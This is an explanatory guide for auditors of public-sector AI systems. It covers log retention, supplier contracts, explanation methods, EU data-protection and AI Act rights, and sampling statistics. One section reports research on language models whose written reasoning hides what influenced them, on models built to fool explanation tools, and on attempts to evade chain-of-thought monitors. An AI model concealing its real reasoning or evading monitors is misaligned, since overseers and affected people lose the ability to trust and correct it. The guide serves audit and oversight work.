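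Logs take up so little storage that space is a weak excuse for not keeping them. At 20 kilobytes each, the records of 100,000 decisions a year would take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scanned documents of 1 megabyte per claim would add 100 gigabytes. Keeping old models in working order is harder, because they may depend on software that no longer receives security updates. An agency could keep a working copy of each version until auditors finish auditing the year it was used, and only the code, weights and documentation after that.

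### Suppliers and trade secrets

Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that the provider or deployer controls. If a supplier runs the model and the contract gives the agency no access to the logs, the agency may have nothing to keep. If a third company hosts the system, the provider and the agency might both claim not to control the logs.

The contract therefore matters as much as the law. Brand and colleagues include technical documentation, access to the supplier's data and monitoring after launch among the points that public bodies should consider when they buy AI. For an audit trail, a contract should also:

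- give the agency complete logs in a format it can read
- state who keeps the logs and for how long, including after the contract ends
- require the supplier to announce new model versions and keep old ones available for an agreed period
- allow the audit office to inspect the logs and test the model, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in protecting their models. The US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to collect documents such as system and data cards from suppliers of large language models. But it cautions agencies against demanding sensitive details such as model weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. An auditor can replay a decision without the weights if the supplier runs the recorded inputs on the model version used for that decision while the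 auditor watches. This is weaker evidence than an independent test because the auditor has to trust that the supplier is using the right version.

Auditors can sometimes rely on an independent report about the supplier's controls, but agencies don't always obtain one. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 approved suppliers of medical note tools had submitted no third-party audit report or security certification.

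### When the records are missing

Missing records can prevent an auditor from finding out whether a system works. The Netherlands Court of Audit checked how the Dutch police managed 48 risks of iTrechter, their profiling system, and found that the police controlled most of the risks at least partly. One police team uses iTrechter to pick out suspicious vehicles on motorways, and officers decide which alerts to follow up. The police did not record what this team's alerts led to, so the court could not establish how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. Without these figures, nobody can calculate the system's precision on the motorways or tell whether it is better than the officers' own judgement.

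The Dutch Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid had a similar problem with OXREC. The probation service's software displays OXREC's result and then immediately asks for the employee's final assessment, so the inspectors could not determine whether employees would have reached a different conclusion without seeing the result. If the software had asked for a provisional assessment before displaying the result, the inspectors could have counted how often employees changed their minds.

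Poor record-keeping is common even without AI. IDM's *Five Years of Warnings Ignored as Government Record Crisis Spirals* reports that the Australian National Audit Office found serious record-keeping deficiencies in more than 90% of its performance audits over five years, including all 45 in 2023-24. An agency that loses basic records such as meeting minutes is unlikely to have a complete log of the thresholds its AI model used.

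If an agency kept no log, an auditor can't recreate one, but can report which conclusions the missing records rule out and ask the agency to start keeping them. If the police recorded the outcome of every motorway alert for three months, the court could then calculate the alerts' precision, which it could not establish in its first audit.

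## How much explanation of a model does an auditor need?

An auditor needs enough explanation to answer the question at hand about a decision, which is usually much less than a full account of how the model works. To check whether a housing benefit agency paid a tenant the right amount, an auditor needs the benefit rules and the tenant's income, and can ignore the model. Explanations matter more when the auditor wants to find the cause of an error or judge whether the agency had good reasons for treating someone as it did.

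### Four things called explanation

Developers, officials and lawyers can mean at least four different things by "explaining" a system, so an agency may supply one kind of explanation when the auditor needs another.

| Explanation | Example from the housing benefit agency | Audit question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the agency intends the system to work | A design document states that the model looks for undeclared income | Is the purpose lawful, and does the software do what the agency approved? |
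| How the model behaves overall | Across 100,000 claims, a gap between declared and registered income raises scores most | Does the model depend on information it shouldn't use? |
| Why one case got its score (a local explanation) | The income gap accounts for most of one tenant's score | Did a wrong or outdated input cause this flag? |
| The legal reasons for the decision | The tenant earns €180 a month more than declared, so the award falls by €54 | Does the law support the decision, and could the tenant challenge it? |

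The model scored the claim from March 2026 at 0.31, above the threshold of 0.22. A local explanation accounts for that score, and so for why a caseworker opened the file. It doesn't explain the smaller award, which follows from the tenant's second job and the rule that each extra euro of income reduces the benefit by 30 cents. A letter that mentioned only a high risk score would therefore give the tenant no legal reason for the smaller award. But the legal reason wouldn't help an auditor find out why the model flagged this tenant and not a neighbour.

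Comparing the explanations can be more useful than reading any one of them. If the design document describes a search for undeclared income, but scores across all claims depend mostly on the tenant's postcode, the model isn't doing what the agency approved.

### Interpretable models

An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard, is simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the result. The agency could use a scorecard that gives a claim three points for an income gap of more than €100 a month, two for a missing payslip and one for a recent move, and flags any claim with at least four points. An auditor can recalculate every score by hand, and can also see without running the scorecard that it never flags a claim unless there is such a gap, because the other two items add up to only three points.

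Because OXREC's weights are readable, the Dutch justice inspectors could compare its weight for drug misuse with the published one and see that it was wrong. This kind of check is much harder for a model made of thousands of decision trees, where a single number means little on its own.

A readable model can still be wrong, since its weights may come from biased records or a guess. It can also lack a proper justification. The Netherlands Court of Audit tested three algorithms in 2021, and for one of them the developers had documented the parameters but not the design of the model. An auditor could look up each setting but not learn why that kind of model was chosen.

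### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. For the March claim, the explanation might be that the score would have been 0.19, and the model would not have flagged the claim, if the registered income had been €1,700 instead of €1,820. An auditor can check this by changing that one input and running the model again. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, so the method also works on a supplier's secret model if the supplier allows test runs.

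One result usually has many counterfactuals. The same claim might also have fallen below the threshold with a lower rent or a larger household, and an agency could choose to show the least embarrassing counterfactual. Auditors should therefore ask for every change to a single input that would have reversed the result, including changes the claimant could not act on. For example, an auditor would want to know that a tenant ten years younger with the same finances would have escaped the check.

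A counterfactual about the model also differs from one about the law. Under the benefit rules, the tenant's award would have been €228 instead of €192 with an income of €1,700, and that is probably the figure the tenant cares about.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published the method in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used version for machine learning.

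Suppose a model uses two inputs, an income gap (A) and a missing payslip (B). The predicted risk is 0.10 for a claim with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.60 with both. Together, A and B therefore raise the predicted risk by 0.50. A's share of this increase depends on which input is added first, so the method averages A's share over both orders.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
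|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B first, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The method gives A 0.30 and B 0.20, which add up to the rise of 0.50. These values don't show how much of the rise depends on A and B occurring together. Alone, A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when a claim has both, and the method splits it equally between them. If the payslip turned up, the risk would therefore fall by 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.30, but an auditor might read B's value as meaning that it would fall by only 0.20.

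Real models have more inputs. Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the values from a sample. These estimates can change slightly from one run to the next.

Shapley values also can't show whether the agency may use an input. If A were the tenant's nationality, it would still receive 0.30. The auditor has to check the law to decide whether using it is acceptable.

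The values also don't show that the score is correct. If only two in ten claims with a risk of 0.60 turn out to be wrong, the prediction is bad, but the method still divides it up in the same way. The method doesn't detect bad data either. If the payslip was in the file but the software failed to find it, B still receives 0.20.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods can give different answers about the same case. One simple method removes each input from the full claim and measures how far the risk falls. Another adds each input to a claim that has neither. Applied to the example above, they give:

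| Method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input from the full claim | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Add one input to a claim with neither | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

These figures are all calculated correctly, but they differ because each method measures something slightly different. The results also depend on whom the developer compares the tenant with. If that person's payslip is also missing, the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and the entire increase of 0.40 is attributed to A.

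All the methods in this example rank A above B, but with real models they may not agree even on that. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Data scientists often resolved such disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

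A developer can also design a model to mislead explanation tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that the tools create to probe a model. The tools then attributed the models' decisions to harmless inputs.

An explanation can mislead an auditor even when the calculation behind it is correct. The auditor should ask which method the agency used, which cases it compared the claim with, and whether it chose both before seeing the results. If a finding depends on one input, the best check is to change that input in a set of real claims and see how the scores change.

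### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can write reasons for its recommendation, and they may read like a conscientious caseworker's. But these reasons are also model output and may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example of this. It traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

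In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models agencies use now.

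Written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing in tasks that required them to work through intermediate steps. So the written steps of a long benefit calculation probably deserve more trust than the reasons a model gives for a quick judgement that a file looks suspicious.

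An audit office could run a version of the hint experiment itself. It would take 100 old files, add a caseworker's note such as "probably fraud" to a copy of each, and run both versions through the model several times. If the note often changes the model's recommendation but rarely appears among the stated reasons, caseworkers can't rely on those reasons to show what influenced the recommendation.

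The stated reasons are still useful as a list of things to check. If the stated reasons for a smaller award are an income of €1,820 and a particular regulation, the auditor can look up both. A recommendation may be legally correct even if the model didn't reach it through the reasons given.

### Are language models black boxes?

In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the algorithms it had audited were not black boxes. None of the three it had examined in detail was self-learning, which the court recognised as one reason they were relatively easy to explain. Their designers had also tried to balance explainability against performance.

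Even so, the court could not establish whether one organisation's algorithm met the ethical principles, because of missing data rather than difficult mathematics. To comply with privacy law, the organisation had not stored the data the algorithm used.

The Dutch finding holds only partly for language models. An auditor can examine the system's purpose, the agency's instructions to the model, the documents the model received and the text it produced, and none of these needs to be a black box. But nobody can read a model's billions of weights as rules. Daniel Lambauer, then a director at the UK's National Audit Office, wrote that much of the progress in machine learning had been in models whose rules are difficult to understand or interrogate. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, as they did when one added 36 and 59, but this requires specialists and access to the weights,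 and it explains only a small part of the model's behaviour.

The court also argued that checking an algorithm's results could be made easier than checking a person's analysis. This may be true even of a language model, because an auditor can give it the same file a hundred times with small changes, which would be impractical with a caseworker.

Audit offices face the same difficulty with their own AI tools. Israel's State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, warned fellow auditors-general in May 2026 that an audit may be hard to defend legally if nobody can trace the AI's conclusions, according to his office's *EUROSAI President, Mr. Matanyahu Englman (SAI Israel)*.

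### Should agencies have to use interpretable models?

Some researchers would require interpretable models for any decision with serious consequences. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate, since simple models often do about as well when the data consist of meaningful items such as income and age.

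An agency can compare an opaque model with a scorecard on its own data. Suppose the opaque model finds 600 wrong claims among its 2,000 flags in a year and the scorecard finds 580. The agency would detect 20 fewer errors a year with the scorecard, but every caseworker and auditor could read it, which seems worthwhile. If the scorecard found only 350, the choice would be much harder.

Others would accept an opaque model if tests show that it works. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The argument is strongest for tasks such as reading scanned payslips, where no short set of rules works well.

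The argument for trusting a model on its results alone, as with a drug, is weaker for decisions about benefits. A drug trial follows everyone who takes part, but the housing benefit agency normally learns whether a claim was correct only if it checks that claim. Good results on past claims also don't guarantee good results when tenants' circumstances change. And a tenant who loses money is entitled to a reason, even if a patient may be content with a drug that works.

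Combining explanations with tests is the most useful approach for auditors. Explanations help them decide where to look, and tests of the model's output show how often it goes wrong. For example, an auditor might obtain local explanations for 50 mistaken flags and find that a missing payslip contributed heavily to 40 of them. The auditor could then discover from the files that the software can't read the payslips of one large employer. The explanations alone would not show how many tenants this affected, so the auditor would test a sample of claims from that employer's staff.

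This takes more work than either approach alone and is hardly worth doing for a tool that sorts incoming post. But if an agency uses an opaque model to decide whom to investigate, an auditor can reasonably expect the agency to have tried a simpler model and kept the results.

### What a person can demand under EU data protection law

People affected by a decision need a different explanation from the one an auditor needs, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weighting. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had found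 her unable to afford the contract.

A Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check the answer, the firm would also have to list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This list would be very useful to an auditor because it contains most of what is needed to recalculate the score.

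The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave CK a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining it, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual showing how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

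An organisation can thus satisfy the GDPR with an explanation that is too thin for an audit, while the documents that satisfy an auditor may be useless to a tenant. To test whether explanation letters describe what was "actually applied", an auditor can draw a sample and compare each stated reason with the recorded inputs and a replay of the score. This would catch a letter that, like the one to CK, doesn't match the result.

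If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did. The ruling gives audit offices no new right of access.

This right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court had already interpreted this condition broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. At the housing benefit agency, the right should cover the 98,000 claims that no official considers. It is less likely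 to cover the flagged claims if caseworkers really investigate them.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in some of these remaining cases. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the organisation has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

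The tenant could get a good answer about the March claim without any Shapley values: a model selected the claim because the declared income differed from the tax register, a caseworker then found a second job in the payslips, and the benefit rules, not the model, determined the new award.

The tenant might not be able to demand this answer. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In their view, it covers in principle any use of a system's output that could significantly influence the decision. But the act's preamble refers to decisions based mainly on the output, so the agency could argue that it based the smaller award on the payslips. The tenant could reply that nobody would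 have asked for the payslips without the flag.

Having a caseworker decide does not by itself take the agency's system out of the high-risk category. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. However, a provider can exempt some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, based on its own assessment. The agency's document-reading model might qualify, even though a misread payslip could cost a tenant money. If it did, Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 would not apply to it, which gives auditors a reason to check the provider's assessment.

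The starting date is unclear too. The EU did not postpone Article 86 when it delayed other provisions in July 2026, so on paper it has applied since 2 August, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems such as the benefits model as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Before the change, a Dutch parliamentary committee, the Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing (2026), warned that delaying the high-risk rules would also delay effective protection of citizens' fundamental rights.

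The amending regulation on EUR-Lex gives public authorities more time to bring their existing systems into compliance. Until August 2030, tenants whose claims go through the agency's 2026 model may therefore have to rely on the GDPR and on national rules that require authorities to give reasons.

A right to an explanation is also of little use to people who don't know whom to ask. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that citizens had no easy way to get information about the algorithms it examined, and that privacy statements were often unclear to non-specialists. One organisation had done better by explaining the legislation in a list of frequently asked questions and a video. An auditor needs no technical skill to test whether an agency's letter is clear. They can give it to a few tenants and ask them why their benefit changed and how they would object.

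## How should auditors sample decisions made with a model?

Auditors should draw their sample at random from all the decisions, including those where the model raised no concern. They can sample some groups of cases more heavily than others, provided they know each case's chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. The number of cases they need depends mainly on how low an error rate they have to show.

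### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If a share p of all claims were wrong, each draw would have a chance of 1 − p of producing a correct claim, and n draws would have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of producing only correct ones. The auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below p once that chance is no more than 5%, which means:

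n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5% the formula gives 59 claims, and for 1% it gives 299. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers. Once there are several thousand claims, the total hardly matters, so 59 checks are about as informative for ten million claims as for 10,000.

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) contains almost the same figures. When GAO's auditors test whether transactions complied with the law, they generally tolerate an error rate of 5%, and many expect to find no errors. In that case, they check at least 58 cases if the agency's own controls are ineffective, one fewer than the formula gives because of rounding. If the controls work, 32 cases are enough, because the auditors can accept 80% confidence. Auditors who expect a few errors need a larger sample. For tests of controls at 90% confidence, auditors can accept no errors in 45 cases,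 one in 78 or two in 105.

Auditors can easily misread a sample with no errors. If 1% of the housing benefit agency's claims are wrong, an auditor who checks 59 has a 55% chance of finding no errors, even though the agency makes 1,000 a year.

If auditors cannot check a case, GAO requires them to count it as an error unless they find another way to test it or it would not change their conclusion. If the agency has deleted the model's inputs for three of the 59 claims, the auditor can't replace those claims with better-documented ones.

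### Why one test can be enough for a fixed rule

Software applies a written rule the same way every time. *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021), from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), lists this consistency among the benefits of IT. GAO therefore allows auditors to observe only one or a few instances of a control built into software, although their conclusion also depends on the IT general controls.

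The agency's entitlement software might check whether the tenant's savings exceed the limit, whether the rent is weekly and whether the tenant lives alone. Three yes/no checks produce at most eight paths through the program. An auditor can enter one invented claim for each path, plus a few at the boundaries, such as savings exactly at the limit. If every result is right and nobody has changed the program, the auditor has good evidence about how it treats all claims on those paths. The main danger is a path the auditor doesn't know about, such as the one the program takes when the rent is missing.

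A correct result for one tenant is weak evidence that a predictive model will be right about the next, even though the model returns the same score for the same inputs. For example, a document-reading model may read payslips from a hundred employers correctly and misread those from another because of their layout. Nobody wrote a rule that separates the payslips it can read from those it can't, so the auditor has no list of conditions to test and needs many real cases.

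Most systems combine both kinds of software. The comparison between a score and the threshold of 0.22 is a fixed rule, so a few tests are enough. But the auditor should also sample decisions as they reached the tenant. The European Data Protection Board's checklist *AI Auditing* (2024) warns that systems that perform very well in development can prove inefficient or harmful when auditors examine the whole process.

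### The claims nobody checked

Caseworkers confirmed 600 of the model's 2,000 flags, a precision of 30%, but the agency can't calculate recall because nobody checks the other 98,000 claims.

An auditor draws 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged claims at random and finds that 20, or 2%, are wrong. That implies about 1,960 wrong claims among the unflagged ones. Adding the 600 wrong claims that the model flagged gives about 2,560 in total. The model's recall, the share of wrong claims it flagged, is then 600/2,560, or about 23%.

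An estimate based on only twenty errors is imprecise. The 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged claims runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, or roughly 1,200 to 3,000 missed errors, so recall could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%. If the auditor had checked only 100 unflagged claims and found two wrong, the estimate would be the same, but the interval for recall would run from about 8% to 72%.

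The model can still be useful despite its low recall. It finds errors at nearly twelve times the rate of random checks. The agency can make only 2,000 checks, so even if every flag had been correct, the model would have caught only 78% of the 2,560 errors. The auditor should also ask how much money each error involves. If the errors the model caught averaged €120 a month and those it missed averaged €40, it found 23% of the wrong claims but 48% of the money involved in them.

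GAO's usual tolerance of 5% is too loose here, because 5% of the unflagged claims is 4,900, more than all the estimated errors together. An auditor who checked 59 unflagged claims and found no errors could conclude only that the model probably caught at least 11% of the wrong claims. GAO set these sample sizes for ordinary transactions and controls, and Brand and colleagues point out that audit offices' current standards were developed without AI in mind.

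### When the checkers make mistakes

All these estimates assume that the checks are accurate. Auditors use the term "non-sampling risk" for the danger that the checks are wrong, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

Errors are rare among unflagged claims, so even a few false alarms by checkers can distort the estimate. If checkers wrongly reject 1% of correct claims, about ten of the 20 errors found in the sample aren't errors. Removing them lowers the estimated number of missed errors to around 990 and raises estimated recall from 23% to 38%, assuming that the checks of flagged claims were accurate.

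If checkers overlook one error in five among both flagged and unflagged claims, the agency underestimates its total errors, but the estimate of recall stays the same because both error counts are too low by the same proportion. If they overlook errors only among unflagged claims, which is plausible when they expect those claims to be fine, true recall is about 20%, and the estimate is too high.

The auditor can reduce both problems by mixing flagged and unflagged claims and hiding the scores. Two people should check each claim independently, and a third should decide where they disagree. Measuring how well caseworkers review flagged claims in normal work requires a separate test.

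### Who has sampled unflagged cases?

German tax law already requires a random check of this kind. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by a state audit office, explains how the tax administration's risk management system picks out points in a return for officials to check. Officials are generally supposed to deal only with those points, but since 2016 the law has also required the system to select enough returns at random, which officials must examine in full.

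The requirement matters because the system can issue a tax assessment without an official seeing the return (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements*, 2021). A random sample is useful only if officials examine it carefully. According to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's audit office, the state parliament asked the government in 2022 to fix defects in the risk management system. In its reply, the finance ministry discussed special quality assurance teams for the randomly selected cases.

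The tax administration, not the audit offices, carries out these checks. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, came closer to doing such checks itself when it examined applications that the social security agency, the INSS, had refused. According to Correio da Manhã (2025), the auditors found faults in 10.94% of the automatic refusals from January to May 2024 and 13.20% of the manual refusals from 2023.

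This doesn't prove that the software decides better than officials, because the two samples cover different periods and the software may get the simpler cases. Anota Manaus, a news site, reported that a further 28.64% of the automatic refusals contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal. Depending on how many did, the share of wrong refusals could be between about 11% and 40%.

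The TCU's sample covered only people who had been turned down, so it can't show how often the software granted a benefit by mistake. The INSS planned a pilot to review both automatic refusals and automatic grants.

No audit office appears to have published a random sample of the cases a risk-scoring model did not flag. Some could perhaps do so with few new checks. The DWP's annual estimates of fraud and error use samples of benefit claims, most of which its models presumably never flagged. If the DWP recorded the model's score next to each sampled claim, its auditors could estimate recall from checks that officials already have to make. GAO encourages its auditors to use one sample for several tests where they can.

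### Sampling some groups more heavily

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. Auditors can avoid this by stratifying, which means dividing the decisions into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. They then have to weight each group's results by its share of the full population.

In this example, the auditor divides the 98,000 unflagged claims by score and checks a tenth of those just below the threshold of 0.22, but far fewer of the rest:

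| Score | Claims | Checked | Wrong | Claims that each error represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to just under 0.22 | 4,000 | 400 | 56 | 10 | 560 |
| 0.02 to just under 0.10 | 24,000 | 300 | 12 | 80 | 960 |
| Under 0.02 | 70,000 | 300 | 2 | 233 | 467 |
| Total | 98,000 | 1,000 | 70 | | 1,987 |

An auditor who found 70 errors in the 1,000 claims and did not weight the results would conclude that 7% of unflagged claims were wrong and report nearly 6,900 missed errors, more than three times the correct number.

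Oversampling near the threshold helps the auditor judge whether the agency set the right threshold. If the agency lowered it to 0.10, caseworkers would check 4,000 more claims and find about 560 more errors. About one in seven of the extra checks would find an error, compared with three in ten of their current checks. Parliament or the ministry can then decide whether the extra checks are worth paying for.

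This sample does little to improve the estimate of all missed errors. The margin of error on the total is about 850 either way, almost the same as for a simple random sample of 1,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 70,000 claims with the lowest scores, where one more error found in the sample would add 233 to the estimated total. Checking 120, 400 and 480 claims in the three groups instead would reduce the margin to about 730. An auditor therefore needs to decide before drawing the sample whether the threshold or the total matters more.

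Dividing claims by model version is also useful. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international sampling standard, states that auditors can project the results from one group only to that group. If they checked only claims scored by version 3.2, they would have no evidence about version 3.1. When the TCU audited Brazil's benefit payroll for 2023, it similarly grouped benefits by the date they were granted: 2023, 2020 to 2022, and 2016 to 2019.

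Auditors may also want separate samples for types of claim that the model could handle badly. If 500 of the unflagged tenants are self-employed and pay weekly rent, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about five of them. Separate samples also work for comparing groups with different protected characteristics, although those comparisons raise further questions.

Each extra division makes the groups smaller. Four score bands, three versions and five claim types would create 60 groups, and an auditor who spread 1,000 checks evenly would make about 17 in each. The auditor would learn more by choosing one or two divisions that could change the conclusion.

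### Testing every claim

Sometimes the auditor doesn't need a sample. GAO notes that automated tools make it possible to test every item in a population. The auditor could recalculate all 100,000 housing benefit awards from the recorded incomes and rents, and search for:

- two claims for the same home or by the same tenant
- awards above the legal maximum
- payments that continued after a tenant's death
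- claims with a score above the threshold that no caseworker received

Tests run on every claim have no sampling error, and they find rare problems that a random sample of 1,000 would probably miss. If 30 of 100,000 claims are duplicates, such a sample has about a 26% chance of including any of them.

Automated tests often produce a list of suspicious cases rather than proven errors. The TCU uses them on Brazilian benefits because the payments are too numerous and scattered for a conventional review of documents. It sends the benefits that probably contain an error to the INSS for examination. Two claims at one address may be a duplicate, or they may come from two flats in the same building, so an auditor who wants to report the number of errors must check at least a random sample of the flagged cases.

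A full-population test also can't show whether the recorded facts were true. When the INSS's internal auditors read the files for 261 automatic refusals, they found that 110 (42%) resulted from information applicants had entered in the form that conflicted with their own attachments or the agency's records. Rerunning the refusal rules on those entries would presumably have produced the same refusals.

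It therefore makes sense to alternate between the two methods. When errors in a sample share a feature, such as payslips from one employer, the FRC suggests auditors can identify every item with that feature and check those too. They should be slow to dismiss an odd error as a one-off, because the FRC's standard treats genuine anomalies as extremely rare and requires further evidence before an auditor accepts one.

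### After an update

A sample is evidence only about the versions of the model that made the sampled decisions. If the agency replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 in July, the auditor's results from a spring sample don't show how well the new version works.

The auditor can test version 3.3 on the claims that people have already checked, because a new model doesn't change whether an old claim was right. Suppose version 3.3 flags 2,000 of the 100,000 old claims, as version 3.2 did. These include 540 of the 600 errors that version 3.2 caught and five of the 20 errors found in the random sample of claims it didn't flag. Each of those five represents 98 claims, so version 3.3 would have caught about 540 + 490 = 1,030 of the 2,560 errors. Its recall on the old claims is about 40%, up from 23%. The improvement depends heavily on those five claims. If version 3.3 had flagged only three of them,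 its recall would be 33%.

This shortcut fails if the developers used the checked claims to train version 3.3, so the audit office should keep its sample results out of the training data. The shortcut also can't show how well the new version handles claims from tenants whose circumstances differ from those in the old claims, so the office still needs to check some new ones.

When a model is updated often, regular small samples work better than one large check a year. If the agency checked 25 randomly chosen unflagged claims every week, it would have 1,300 results after a year, and 150 for a version used for only six weeks. If those 150 contained no errors, the agency could be 95% confident that the version's error rate on unflagged claims was below 2%. The audit office could recheck part of the agency's sample instead of drawing its own.

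Changes to fixed rules can be just as risky. The CGU, the Brazilian government's internal auditor, identified a high risk of wrong automatic decisions after the social security agency, the INSS, introduced new rules for refusing benefits. An auditor can test new rules without a large random sample, but needs to test every path the rules created or changed.

### Generative models and agents

A generative model can give different answers each time it runs on the same file, so an auditor has to choose how many files to sample and how many times to run the model on each. Ten runs on each of 50 files produce 500 summaries, but these are much less useful for estimating how often the model fails than single summaries of 500 different files, because when one run on a file fails, the others tend to fail too.

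Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases like this:

files × runs / (1 + (runs − 1) × r)

Here r measures how similar the results for one file are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.8, the 500 summaries give about as much information as 61 independent ones. To estimate how often summaries contain errors, the auditor should therefore check one summary from each of many files, preferably the stored one that the caseworker read.

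Repeated runs are more useful for finding the cause of an error. If all ten summaries of a file omit the rent increase, the auditor should look at the lease, the search software or the agency's instructions to the model. If only one omits it, chance probably played a part, and the agency may need a check that catches occasional omissions. Even 59 runs without an error on one file show only that the model rarely fails on that file.

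Auditors of an AI agent should sample whole cases rather than single steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it handles only 85% of eight-step cases without an error. Auditors should also include cases in which the agent stopped early or passed the work to a caseworker, since a list of completed cases would leave out many of its failures.

### Getting more from fewer checks

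Checking 1,000 claims properly is expensive, so auditors may be tempted to start with a small sample and add cases if the result disappoints them. GAO considers this generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it in advance, because it raises the chance of accepting a population with too many errors. Suppose an auditor plans to accept an error rate below 5% if 59 claims contain no errors, but finds one. The auditor adds 34 claims, because one error would have been acceptable in a sample of 93 planned from the start, and finds no more. Expanding the sample this way raises the chance of accepting a population in which 5% of claims are wrong from about 5% to 7.5%.

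Newer statistical methods allow auditors to look at the results as they go. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, for estimating what share of a sum of money is misstated, in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. It uses confidence sequences, intervals that the auditor can update after every check and that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. An audit can therefore end as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

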